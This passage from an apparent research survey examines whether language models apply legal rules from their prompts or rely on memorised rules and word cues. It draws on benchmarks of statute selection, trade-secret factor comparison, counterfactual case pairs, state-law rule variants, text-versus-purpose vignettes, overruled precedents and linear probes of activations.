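- Li showed a jeweller a fake gold ring. The jeweller believed it was real and swapped it for a real one.
- A jeweller showed Li a real gold ring. Li swapped it for a fake one, and the jeweller believed it was real.

Apart from an extra "Li" in the theft case, the two cases use exactly the same words. When the jeweller makes the swap, Li commits fraud, because a false belief leads the jeweller to hand over the real ring. When Li makes the swap, he commits theft, because the jeweller, though also deceived, never agrees to part with the real ring.

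The words "fake" and "believed" suggest fraud in both cases, so a system that relies on them will mistake the theft for fraud. A model has to work out who swapped the rings and whether the owner chose to hand his over.

To test such boundaries, the researchers gave the systems groups of similar statutes and asked which ones applied. When at least one did, GPT-5.2 on its own chose exactly the right ones in 58.6% of cases. It left out an applicable statute in 39.4% of cases and chose a similar but wrong one in only 6.4%, so its main problem was missing statutes rather than confusing similar ones, such as theft and fraud. LexGuard was exactly right in 88.7% of cases, but it missed the applicable statute in all four cases about smuggling and all four about safety accidents.

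### Comparing cases by their factors

Lawyers must also decide which facts matter when they compare a case with a precedent. No two cases are identical, so a lawyer who wants to avoid an unfavourable precedent must find a difference that could justify another outcome. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this task using the trade-secret factors from CATO.

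In the worked example, the company in the precedent case lost because it had no security measures (F19). The company in the new case also had none and had waived confidentiality (F23), but the defendant knew the information was confidential (F21).

Task 1 is to list the distinctions, which are differences that make the precedent a worse guide. F21 is a distinction because it favours the new plaintiff and is missing from the precedent, which the defendant won. F23 is also missing from the precedent, but it favours the defendant, so it gives no reason to depart from that result.

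Task 2 is to judge whether a distinction between two cases is significant, using a diagram that links factors to broader legal questions. A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it supports a point that nothing in the other case supports. The opponent can downplay it if the other case supports the point in another way. F21 is a significant distinction because it supports the claim that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, and nothing in the precedent supports that claim. The diagram also contains weak links, which a strong opposing factor can block.

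Task 3 is to find every significant distinction between two cases. An answer counts only if the whole list is correct.

The researchers tested six models from 2025 on 253 items per task. Each case had four factors, and the correct answers came from a program that applies the formal rules.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
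| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

This drop probably reflects difficulty combining factors more than a lack of legal concepts. The models received labels such as "F19_No-Security-Measures(d)", where "d" marks a factor that favours the defendant, so they did not have to recognise facts in prose. The prompt also supplied the diagram and the definitions. Someone who knew nothing about trade secrets could solve all three tasks by following the diagram's links.

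The errors and the effect of reasoning both fit this explanation. In one Task 3 item, gpt-oss-120b missed a link from "invasive techniques" to a broader legal issue and therefore wrongly called another factor significant. Qwen3 did much better when it could reason before answering, and reasoning should help a model follow a diagram even if its knowledge of law stays the same.

Some of the fall is expected, because Task 3 repeats the Task 2 judgment for several distinctions. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each one correctly 92.1% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all eight right about 52% of the time ($0.921^8$). It scored 23.3%, so either Task 3 contained harder distinctions or GPT-5 had trouble keeping track of the whole problem. Qwen3's 34.0% is about what independent errors on four or five distinctions would produce.

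Zhang and colleagues also report that models consistently reasoned for longer when they were wrong. In Task 2, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, used slightly fewer tokens for its wrong answers in Tasks 2 and 3. Where models did reason for longer, the reason might be that harder items take more tokens.

The perfect scores in Task 1 are equally weak evidence of legal understanding, because a model can get them just by comparing two lists of labels. Replacing the factor names with meaningless codes would show whether knowing the concepts helps. Giving the models the same cases in prose would test whether they can recognise the factors.

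### When a changed word gives the answer away

The main problem with sensitivity tests returns when the facts are written in prose, because an edit that changes the legal outcome usually changes the words too. If we turn passage A into passage D, the phrase "shared drive with no access controls" disappears and the correct answer changes from yes to no, so the keyword detector passes the test. Similarly, a model could add Article 67 whenever the word "surrendered" appears, without representing what makes a surrender voluntary.

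Careful legal review doesn't remove this problem. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) contains 11,478 pairs covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. Each pair consists of a case whose facts establish the charge and a version that a language model rewrote so that a single decisive condition fails, for example because the defendant acts in self-defence or is too young to be criminally responsible. Two law students independently reviewed every candidate pair, and a law professor decided the 12% on which they disagreed.

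The rewriting instructions ban obvious giveaways such as "not guilty", but they require every case of mental incapacity to mention a forensic psychiatric evaluation and every case of youth to state the defendant's age. A model could learn to acquit based on the phrase "psychiatric evaluation", even though a real evaluation may find that the defendant was fully responsible.

Training the small model Qwen3-8B on about 9,200 of these pairs raised its F1 score on new pairs from 70.6 to 98.9 out of 100. Wang and colleagues then tested it on two other collections of cases. For each case, they prepared a full version, a shorter version that still established the charge, a version missing a decisive fact, and a bare accusation.

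When a version did not establish the charge, the trained model wrongly found that it did 94% of the time in one collection and 97% in the other, up from 85% and 63% before training on the pairs. The near-perfect score on pairs therefore did not carry over to these judgments.

The researchers suggest that the model learned shortcuts from how they constructed the pairs. This is plausible, but the second test also differs legally from the first. In the training pairs, the innocent version states something that rules out the charge, whereas in the second test the text only omits a fact needed for conviction. A model that had learned to predict guilt unless the text rules out the charge would fail the second test, even though it had learned part of the law.

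Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, found a similar failure on real acquittals. They compared a model that other researchers had trained on artificial innocent cases with Qwen-2.5-7B, which had no such training but received a structured legal prompt. The table shows how often each model wrongly predicted a conviction.

| Innocent cases | Trained on artificial cases | Structured prompt only |
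|---|---|---|
| Artificial, from the training collection | 9.3% | 53.2% |
| Artificial, from another collection | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Real South Korean acquittals | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Jeong and Lee conclude that the trained model relied on artificial signs of innocence. But the real acquittals were also harder for a model without this training (second column). These acquittals come from another country, and the judgments often describe the facts from the prosecution's point of view. Still, the training removed most errors on cases like the training cases and almost none on real ones, as we would expect if the model had mainly learned cues.

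### Changing the facts while keeping the words

Researchers can limit this confound by rearranging words instead of replacing them. The two versions in each row below contain exactly the same words.

| What changes | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Teller paid Norvale's chemist for the formula. | Norvale paid Teller's chemist for the formula. |
| What the negation covers | The engineer signed the nondisclosure agreement but not the visitors' book. | The engineer signed the visitors' book but not the nondisclosure agreement. |
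| Order of events | Chen attacked Wang with a knife, and then Wang broke Chen's arm. | Wang broke Chen's arm, and then Chen attacked Wang with a knife. |

If Norvale sues Teller for taking its formula, the payment supports its case only in version 1. The engineer has promised to keep the information secret, and the defendant Wang can claim self-defence, only in version 1 too. A later attack can't justify what Wang has already done. The researchers Wang and colleagues applied the same legal principle when they checked the timing in their self-defence cases, but they didn't keep the vocabulary constant.

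Changing some facts requires changing the words that state them. To change a defendant's age or the weight of a drug, for example, researchers have to change a number. They can then test many values on both sides of the legal threshold, including pairs on the same side, such as 2 and 9 grams, for which the answer should stay the same. For mental incapacity, both versions of a case could mention a psychiatric evaluation and differ only in its finding.

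Keeping the vocabulary constant does not rule out every shortcut. If Chen always attacks first in the self-defence cases, a model can learn to acquit whenever the text begins with "Chen". The names and the order in which events are described therefore have to vary independently of the answer. For example, "Before Wang broke Chen's arm, Chen attacked him with a knife" describes the events of version 1 but mentions Wang first.

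A model may also fail these tests because it misread the sentence rather than because it lacks the legal concept. A plain question such as "Who attacked first?" helps to distinguish these causes. If the model answers correctly but accepts self-defence in both versions, it has identified who attacked first but failed to connect that fact to the law.

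## Does a model apply the rule it is given or a rule it has memorised?

A model can get a changed case right without using the rule in its prompt. Textbooks explain self-defence and theft many times over, so a model trained on them may have memorised the rules, and prompts usually give the same ones. To find out whether a model applies the rule in the prompt or the one it has memorised, researchers have to give it a rule that can't have been in its training data, or one that differs from the memorised rule.

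### Statutes that nobody has enacted

The simplest way to exclude memory is to make up the law. Here is an invented statute:

- Every *selt* and every *drune* is a *morp*.
- A morp registered before May is a *tavvit*.
- A tavvit pays no fee. Every other morp pays $50.

Oda is a drune registered in March. A reader who has never seen these words can work out that Oda pays nothing and that a drune registered in June would pay $50. The words get their meaning only from the links between them, like "tû-tû" in Ross's story, and no training text has paired "drune" with an answer.

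Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) ran an early test with made-up law in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* They used text-davinci-003, then the most capable version of GPT-3. It beat the best published results on SARA, an existing set of questions about US tax statutes, but made several types of clear error. They found that its knowledge of the real statutes was imperfect. They then wrote simple made-up statutes, and GPT-3 did poorly on straightforward questions about them.

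The model is long out of date, but the comparison is still useful. A mistake on SARA could occur because a partly memorised provision interferes with the one in the prompt, but this can't explain a mistake about a statute that the researchers had just written.

Passing such a test would show less than failing it does, because a simple program could answer the question about Oda by matching strings. It would find "drune", move to "morp", find "morp" again, and compare two dates, without having to decide whether a lock or a password was a reasonable precaution.

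An invented rule about ordinary facts is a more demanding test. Suppose a statute protected a formula only if its owner had left it open to everyone in the building. Norvale would then have protection in passages A and B and none in C and D, the reverse of real trade-secret law. A model that represents "left unprotected" as a link between facts and consequences could still recognise the same facts and attach the new consequence to them. A model that has only learned to associate careless storage with losing would get all four passages wrong.

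Later studies have mostly kept real law and changed something else. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to replace the case names and citations in its questions with plausible invented ones, leaving the facts and structure unchanged. This stops a model from using a case's name as a cue, though it might still recognise a well-known case from its facts.

*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) generates new problems on demand about US bankruptcy law, where exemption statutes let a debtor keep property up to a dollar limit. For example, a debtor might own a car worth $6,000 and keep it by combining a $4,000 exemption for vehicles with a $3,000 exemption for any property. A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that did not exist when it was trained, but it may well have memorised the statutes. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan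 and colleagues, 2026) returns to tax law with an evaluation that accounts for contamination, meaning test material in the training data.

| What researchers make up | What the model can't recall | What it may still recall |
|---|---|---|
| Names and citations | the case by its name | the facts, the decision and the law |
| Facts | the answer to this problem | the statute and similar problems |
| The rule | the rule itself | a real rule on the same subject |

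The last row is the most interesting, because a remembered rule on the same subject can give a different answer.

### Majority, minority and hypothetical rules

American states often answer the same legal question differently. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* (ICML 2026), Doyle and Tucker treat these differences as a natural experiment. They use the rule most states follow (the majority rule), a rule only a few follow (a minority rule), and add a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted. The training data presumably contain the most text about the majority rule and none about the hypothetical one.

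An invented example shows how such a test works. A pedestrian loses $100,000 in an accident that was 30% her own fault.

| Rule in the prompt | States that use it | What she recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce damages by her share of the fault | nearly all | $70,000 |
| No damages if she was at fault at all | a few, including Maryland and Virginia | $0 |
| Reduce damages by double her share | none | $40,000 |

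All three rules are easy to apply. A model that reads the rule in its prompt should be equally accurate with each.

Doyle and Tucker tested rules on damages, hearsay (roughly, repeating in court what someone said elsewhere) and noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. For each area, they wrote eight to twelve fact patterns, designed so that each rule led to a definite result and changing the rule changed that result. They used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question.

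The models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules, and in between on hypothetical ones. The researchers conclude that performance on legal tasks may depend on similarity to the training data rather than on a general ability to reason about law. They also conclude that a common rule may interfere with a model's use of an uncommon rule that contradicts it.

### Why hypothetical rules did not come last

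Unfamiliarity alone does not explain these results. The models did worse on the minority rules than on the hypothetical ones, even though they had seen at least some text about the minority rules and none about the hypothetical ones.

Interference can produce the observed order. Suppose a model answers from its memory of the majority rule in a share $r$ of cases. In the rest, it applies the rule in the prompt and gets it right with probability $c$. Its accuracy is then

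$$\text{majority rule}=r+(1-r)\,c \qquad\qquad \text{any other rule}=(1-r)\,c$$

as long as the other rule always gives a different answer. With $r=0.2$ and $c=0.9$, it scores 92% on majority rules and 72% on minority rules. If memory intrudes only half as often on a hypothetical rule ($r=0.1$), the score there is 81%. Even if the strange rule is also a little harder to apply, with $c=0.85$, the score is about 77%, still above the minority rule.

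This explanation only works if memorised rules interfere less when the prompt gives a hypothetical rule. It isn't obvious why they would, since the hypothetical rule also contradicts the majority rule. One possible reason is that casebooks discuss the majority and minority rules together, in nearly the same vocabulary. The minority rule, which bars a careless plaintiff from recovering, is called "contributory negligence", and the majority rule is called "comparative negligence". The minority rule's familiar wording could therefore easily act as a lexical cue for the majority rule. A hypothetical rule that doubles someone's share of the fault has no similarly worded alternative, so the model may have to rely on the prompt.

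An intermediate score on the hypothetical rule could also arise because some legal questions have only two answers, such as whether evidence is admissible. Three rules can't all give different answers to such a question, so the hypothetical rule must agree with one of the others. If it agrees with the majority rule on half of the fact patterns, a model with $r=0.2$ throughout scores 92% on those and 72% on the rest. The average is 82%, between the majority-rule and minority-rule scores, even though the model falls back on memory equally often for hypothetical and minority rules.

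Examining the wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations. In the accident example, a model that answers $70,000 under the Maryland rule has used the majority rule, while one that answers $30,000 has made some other mistake. If a question has only two possible answers, every mistake on a minority rule looks like interference.

The number of states is also an imperfect measure of how much text a model has seen. California is in the minority in refusing to enforce most noncompete agreements, but lawyers have written about its position at great length. *Place Matters* (2025) gives some support to the assumption that the amount of text affects a model's answers. It found that models make up legal facts at different rates for different places, and suggests that they make up less about a law when there is more text about it online. The researchers could not check this because the companies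 that make the models don't disclose their training data.

The abstract of the state-law study ranks the three kinds of rule but does not give the size of the gaps between them. Each area has only eight to twelve fact patterns, so a single pattern changes the area's score by 8 to 12 percentage points. Law students' results on the same items would also help, since a minority rule might be harder for people too.

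A result from chess makes interference more plausible. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested models on a variant in which every capture blows up the neighbouring pieces, using 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave away 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under the atomic rules as under the ordinary ones, and more reasoning reduced the gap. We would expect such a gap if the models kept playing moves they remembered from ordinary chess, though some of it may come from the game itself, because an explosion can destroy a king and end the game at once, so mistakes tend to do more damage.

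### A rule's text and its purpose

The fullest evidence on the other side is in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2026). Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan ran five experiments with 13 models in all, and argue that the models have a general ability to apply rules and that memorisation can't explain it.

Their experiments rely on the fact that a rule's text and purpose can conflict. Suppose a flat bans shoes to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the text of the rule but leaves the floor clean, while someone with filthy bare feet complies with the text but dirties the floor. Earlier research had found that people give weight to both text and purpose when they judge whether someone broke a rule.

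The first experiment, Study 1A, used four rules: no dogs in a restaurant, no vehicles in a park, no shoes indoors and no shooting wild animals. For each rule, short stories called vignettes cover every combination of whether a case violates the rule's text and whether it violates its purpose. Researchers had published one set of vignettes in 2023, and Nunes and colleagues wrote a matching new set. The table summarises both sets for the restaurant rule.

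| Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? | Published vignette | New vignette |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Joe brings his unruly dog | Vicky brings her noisy dog |
| yes | no | Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog |
| no | yes | Bill brings his naughty monkey | Paula brings her squawking parrot |
| no | no | Steve and his colleagues have dinner | Josh and Lara have lunch |

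People and models rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person broke the rule. Writing $m$ for the average rating, with the first subscript for text and the second for purpose (1 for violated, 0 for not), the effect of text is roughly

$$B_{\text{text}}=\frac{(m_{11}+m_{10})-(m_{01}+m_{00})}{2}$$

and the effect of purpose swaps $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$. A reader who cares only about the letter of the rule has a large text effect and a purpose effect of zero.

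The study tested 115 people and four models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, with 240 runs per model. These models are now outdated, but the new vignettes are unlikely to have been in their training data. The latest training cut-off was May 2024, and the vignettes were not yet online when the researchers finished collecting data in January 2025.

| Effect on the 7-point rating | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
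|---|---|---|
| Text, people | 3.08 | 2.78 |
| Text, the four models | between 3.08 and 4.2 | between 2.62 and 3.54 |
| Purpose, the four models | between 1.7 and 2.56 | between 2.43 and 3.19 |

Text and purpose both affected every model's ratings, on old and new vignettes. The researchers had expected both sets to produce the same results, but people gave slightly less weight to text in the new set, and so did all four models. Nunes and colleagues find this striking, since memorising people's answers to the published vignettes could not have taught a model that responses would differ for vignettes that didn't exist yet.

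A second experiment (Study 1B) used newer, cheaper models: Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The effects of text and purpose persisted after changes to the system prompt and a reversal of the rating scale, and text again had less effect in the new vignettes. The new vignettes were online by then, so the models may have seen them before. But every model's average ratings correlated more closely with people's on the new vignettes than on the published ones, whereas recall of published answers would have produced the opposite pattern.

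### New wording, familiar cases

These results are strong evidence against verbatim recall but weaker evidence against recall of a type of case, because the new vignettes follow the old ones closely. For example, a service dog replaces a guide dog, and a parrot replaces a monkey. The four rules are also the same, and "no vehicles in the park" has been a stock example in legal philosophy since H. L. A. Hart used it in 1958. The training data must contain many discussions of whether an ambulance or a war memorial breaks that rule.

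A model that relies on memory can even appear to take a rule's purpose into account. Many countries legally require restaurants to admit guide dogs. A model that had memorised this could answer that neither Derek nor Louis broke the rule, without taking into account why the restaurant banned dogs.

The design also doesn't rule out reliance on lexical cues. In the restaurant vignettes, the word "dog" appears in exactly the cases that break the rule's text, and words like "unruly", "naughty", "noisy" and "squawking" appear in exactly the cases that defeat its purpose. A system that added points for each kind of word would show both effects. It would have to treat squawking as noise, and dogs as relevant to this rule but not to the one about shoes, so it couldn't be a plain keyword detector. But it wouldn't have to determine whether anyone had brought a noisy animal into the restaurant.

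The shift towards purpose can be explained in the same two ways. Perhaps people and models both picked up a subtle difference in how well the new cases fit the rules, or perhaps "squawking" is just a more vivid word than "naughty". The shift among people was small in any case, at about a fifth of the residual standard deviation in the ratings by the researchers' estimate.

It would help to pair passage C with one in which Paula leaves her noisy dog at home and has lunch at the restaurant. The words suggest a breach of both the rule's text and its purpose, but she breaches neither.

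The statistics are also limited because repeated runs of one model aren't equivalent to answers from different people. The researchers tuned each model's randomness to match the spread of human answers, yet the typical standard deviation was 1.16 for people and under 0.6 for Claude 3 and GPT-4o. With so little variation, 240 runs make even tiny differences statistically significant, but they don't show that the pattern would hold beyond the four scenarios. The researchers also had to discard more than a quarter of GPT-4o's ratings, mostly because it failed a check that it was following instructions.

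### Time pressure and reasoning effort

The next two experiments tested for a sign of memorisation that new vignettes can't provide. People judge rules differently when they have to hurry. In the published experiment, some participants had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The table gives the approximate effect, in percentage points, on the share who said the person broke the rule.

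| Condition | Effect of breaking the text | Effect of defeating the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within 4 seconds | 48 | 39 |
| Wait 15 seconds | 66 | 24 |

Nunes and colleagues gave models the same vignettes with a reminder that they had 4 seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for 15 seconds. The reminder doesn't change how long a model computes, because it answers with a single token either way. A model whose answers still follow the human pattern may therefore have memorised it, while one whose answers don't change with the reminder may be applying the rule.

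Being "hurried" or "reflecting" made no difference to the answers of GPT-4o and Llama, but it did affect those of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3. When someone broke a rule's text but not its purpose, Gemini called it a breach 70% of the time after "reflecting" and 54% when "hurried", and Claude did so 98% and 89% of the time. People show the same pattern. When someone defeated only the rule's purpose, Gemini's answers barely changed, and Claude's shifted in the opposite direction from people's. Among the newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash followed the human pattern, while Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini gave purpose more weight after a delay, which people don't. These effects often disappeared when the system prompt or the answer scale changed, unlike the effects of text and purpose.

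The researchers read the mixed results as evidence against memorisation overall, but accept that the smaller models may be more open to that objection. It is hard to say what result would have counted against their view, because they take ignoring the reminder as a sign of competence and a reaction unlike people's as a sign that the model isn't reciting. Even a perfect imitation of people's reactions might not come from memory of the study, because some prompts told the model that it was a participant in an experiment, and a model playing a hurried participant could reasonably answer more hastily.

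The human figures also show why a high correlation with people's judgments proves little. Suppose a system looks only at the text and ignores purpose altogether. If the two effects simply add up and the scenarios don't differ, its answers would correlate with those of people who had to wait at

$$\frac{0.66}{\sqrt{0.66^2+0.24^2}}\approx 0.94$$

The median correlation was 0.91 in Study 1B and 0.78 in the second time-pressure experiment. Purpose had a separate effect in every model, which is much better evidence than these correlations because a system that used only the text would not show that effect.

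The last experiment varied how much models could reason before answering. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B at low, medium and high effort, 60 times each. Text and purpose affected the answers at every level. GPT-OSS found more breaches at low effort, and in Claude Sonnet 5 the effect of text fell from 0.79 to 0.69 as effort rose. The other three showed no detectable change. Nunes and colleagues infer that models apply rules fluently, as people do, without working through a series of steps.

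A keyword detector would also give the same answers at every level of effort, so this result can't show whether the model has a fluent grasp of the rule or is reacting quickly to words. The effort setting may not have changed much either, since Claude Sonnet 5 produced visible reasoning in only 3 of 24 answers at high effort in a small follow-up. The task is also easy, and reasoning helped Qwen3 much more when it had to combine several links to compare trade-secret cases.

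### Precedents that courts have overruled

A model that relies on memory can also go wrong when a court changes a rule. The US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, after almost fifty years of legal writing that described it as good law. Training data that includes this writing contains far more text about the old rule than about the decision to overrule it.

In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (JURIX 2025), Zhang, Savelka and Ashley used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases to test whether models could identify which decisions overrule which. They report that models did worse on older cases than on modern ones and relied on shallow logical heuristics instead of a deeper understanding of the law. The models also produced impossible timelines in complex open-ended tasks, although they handled dates well enough in simple ones.

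The impossible timelines are the clearest sign that a model may not connect the facts to the legal concept. A court can overrule only a decision that already exists, so a 1920 case cannot overrule one from 1950. A model that can give both dates correctly but still answers that it did is not applying this condition. The error might instead come from failing to retrieve details from a long document, which would not show a misunderstanding of overruling. Testing the model on a short text with the same two cases and dates would help distinguish these explanations.

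The weaker results on older cases could mean that models depend on how much text about a decision was in their training data, but changes in how judges write could also explain them. Judges in 1890 wrote differently from judges today, and some overruled a case without using the word "overrule". A model that depends on words like "disapproved", as Belew's small models may have done, would therefore do worse on older opinions even if its training data covered them as well as recent ones.

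### Giving a model the doctrine

The rules given to models so far have been a sentence or two long, but real judges work with doctrine, the body of tests and precedents that courts develop to apply a rule. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, asked whether doctrine guides a model's outcomes or merely supplies the vocabulary for justifying them. Scholars have long debated the same question about human judges. If doctrine only supplies vocabulary, giving it to a model should make little difference to the outcome.

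The researchers used 13 cases from the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly, which Article 11 of the European Convention protects. Models had to predict the court's decision and its reasons under six conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives besides the case |
|---|---|
| Zero Context | nothing |
| Doctrinal Context | the court's four stages of analysis (applicability, interference, justification, consequences) with their questions |
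| Vector | passages from the court's guide to Article 11 that resemble the case |
| Graph | the relevant part of a network linking stages, tests, questions and precedents |
| Vector and Graph, added | both, in separate sections |
| Vector and Graph, fused | a plan of analysis that a model has built from both |

The last four use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. To guard against memorised judgments, the researchers used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 for the main analysis, whose training data ended before the court decided the 13 cases. They also tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose training data may include the decisions.

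Frontier models did well without retrieved material, but retrieval brought both the outcomes and the reasons significantly closer to the court's. The outcome is the better measure, because another language model graded the reasons, and a model can improve its reasons by borrowing the guide's phrases.

This is evidence that text in the prompt changes models' predictions, but weaker evidence that they apply the doctrine in it. The guide summarises precedents, and the Vector condition retrieves passages that resemble the case, so a model could match the case to a similar protest and predict the same result. With 13 cases, each prediction changes accuracy by almost 8 percentage points, and if the court found a violation in most of them, a model that always predicted a violation would also score well. For the newer models, a retrieved passage might also help them recall a judgment from their training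 data.

The doctrine in the prompt was also the real one, so it matched whatever the models remembered. A further test could alter the doctrine, for example by requiring applicants to prove that a ban was unnecessary instead of requiring the state to justify it. A model that applied the doctrine in the prompt rather than the one it remembered would then find fewer violations.

### Do these findings conflict?

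The two main conclusions conflict as general claims about language models. Doyle and Tucker suggest that legal performance may come from similarity to the training data, while Nunes and colleagues see a competence that carries over to new cases. The experiments are easier to reconcile because they test different things.

The signs in Nunes and colleagues' vignettes do not conflict with any well-known rule. For example, no more common rule says that restaurants must admit parrots but not monkeys. A minority rule in state law, however, conflicts with a more common rule that the model has probably read much more about. A model could therefore have learned how rules work in general and still apply the more common rule instead of the one it is given.

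The text-and-purpose experiments would probably not reveal any such lapses. If a model followed the text in four cases out of five and ignored it in the fifth, a text effect of 3.5 would fall to 2.8, about the same as the effect in people on the new vignettes. On an exam with definite answers, the model would lose a fifth of the marks.

The results for hypothetical rules in the state-law study give Nunes and colleagues some support. Models did better on rules that no state has adopted than on real minority rules, so they must be able to apply at least some rules they have never read about. Their trouble with minority rules looks more like a failure to keep to the stated rule than an inability to apply one.

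In the study of misleading EU texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed an altered text rather than what it had memorised. This may differ from the state-law results because the altered text often contained the answer. In the state-law problems, a model has to apply the rule to a set of facts, and it may give the usual outcome for a familiar type of case.

Running both tests on the same models would show whether this is right. A restaurant could host a training evening for dogs and their owners, with a sign that says "No entry without a dog". Vicky arrives with her noisy dog, and Josh and Lara arrive for dinner without one, so Josh and Lara break the rule. A model that can apply rules in general should identify the rule-breakers as reliably as it does with the ordinary sign, while a model that relies on familiar cases will tend to pick Vicky.

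## Can a legal concept be read from a model's internal activations?

A model that picks Vicky as the rule-breaker may still encode in its activations that she obeyed the sign. Researchers look for such information, which the model's answer can't reveal, by training a separate classifier on the activations. If the classifier succeeds, it may be detecting the legal concept or just the vocabulary.

### Training a linear probe

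The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{factor present}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 1, and $b$ is −1. The total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of about 73%. Training the probe adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit a set of labelled passages and leaves the language model unchanged. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so the probe has thousands of weights and can fit almost any labels on the passages used to train it. The researcher therefore has to test it on other passages.

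The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a random passage with the property a higher score than a random passage without it. With $n_+$ passages of the first kind and $n_-$ of the second, it is

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}[s_i>s_j]$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores of the two passages in a pair, and a tie counts as half. If three passages with a factor score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four without it score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the order is right in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. This is more informative than accuracy when a factor is rare. If 4% of passages contain it, a probe that always answers no is 96% accurate, but its AUC is only 0.5.

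### Twenty-six factors in three small models

Zhang and Ashley trained probes for all 26 CATO factors. Real cases usually contain several factors, so they had a language model, Tencent's Hy3, write passages of two to four sentences about one factor each, in varied industries and styles. A second model labelled every passage using all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers kept a passage only if the resulting labels included the intended factor and no others, apart from those the intended factor implies. The final set has 6,992 passages that contain a factor (217 to 324 per factor) and 901 that contain none.

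Human judgments made without seeing the models' labels matched those labels on 217 of 220 audited passages, so the labels seem reliable. However, the filter may also have made the task easier, since models probably disagree most often about passages in which the usual words don't match the legal facts.

The researchers tested Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B, which are small by current standards, at 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded activations about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model's layers and averaged them over the tokens of each passage. They trained a probe for each factor on about half of the passages and tested it on the other half. Each probe's negative examples were passages with no factor or with a different factor, as long as that factor did not imply the one being tested.

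At each factor's best layer, the AUC was between 0.998 and 1.000 in all three models. The researchers chose the best layer using the test passages, which inflates the scores slightly, but this hardly matters for scores so close to 1.

### A word counter does as well

Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier without a language model, using only the passages' words and pairs of neighbouring words. They weighted these with TF-IDF, a standard method. In its simplest form, it multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a passage by $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of passages in the collection and $n$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every passage, such as "the", gets a weight of zero, while a rare word such as "disassembled" gets a high one.

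This lexical baseline also had a near-perfect AUC. Zhang and Ashley therefore conclude that the factors can be read from the activations, but that their test does not distinguish the factors from the wording that expresses them. They add that some passages with and without a factor differ in length, which is another possible cue.

Word counts and the probes both score near 1, so the probe results don't show that the activations contain anything useful beyond vocabulary. Scores of 0.70 for word counts and 0.99 for the probes would have shown that they do. The models may still represent the factors, but we can't tell from these passages.

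The probe's design makes reliance on words particularly easy. Averaging the activations $h_t$ of a passage's $T$ tokens before applying the weights gives the same total as applying the weights to each token and then averaging:

$$w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\Big)+b=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w\cdot h_t+b$$

If each token's activation depended only on the word, the probe would be a weighted word count. Activations also reflect context, particularly in later layers, so a probe can use that context, but it may rely only on the words when they are enough to classify the text.

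The baseline would be much weaker on passages like A to D about Norvale. A classifier that only counts single words must give A and C the same score, and B and D the same score, so two of the four comparisons are ties. Of the other two, A against D and B against C, it gets exactly one right unless those are ties as well. Its AUC is therefore 0.5 whatever weights it has learned. A probe that scored well above 0.5 on many such sets would have to be using more than word counts.

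### Reading a factor from a single feature

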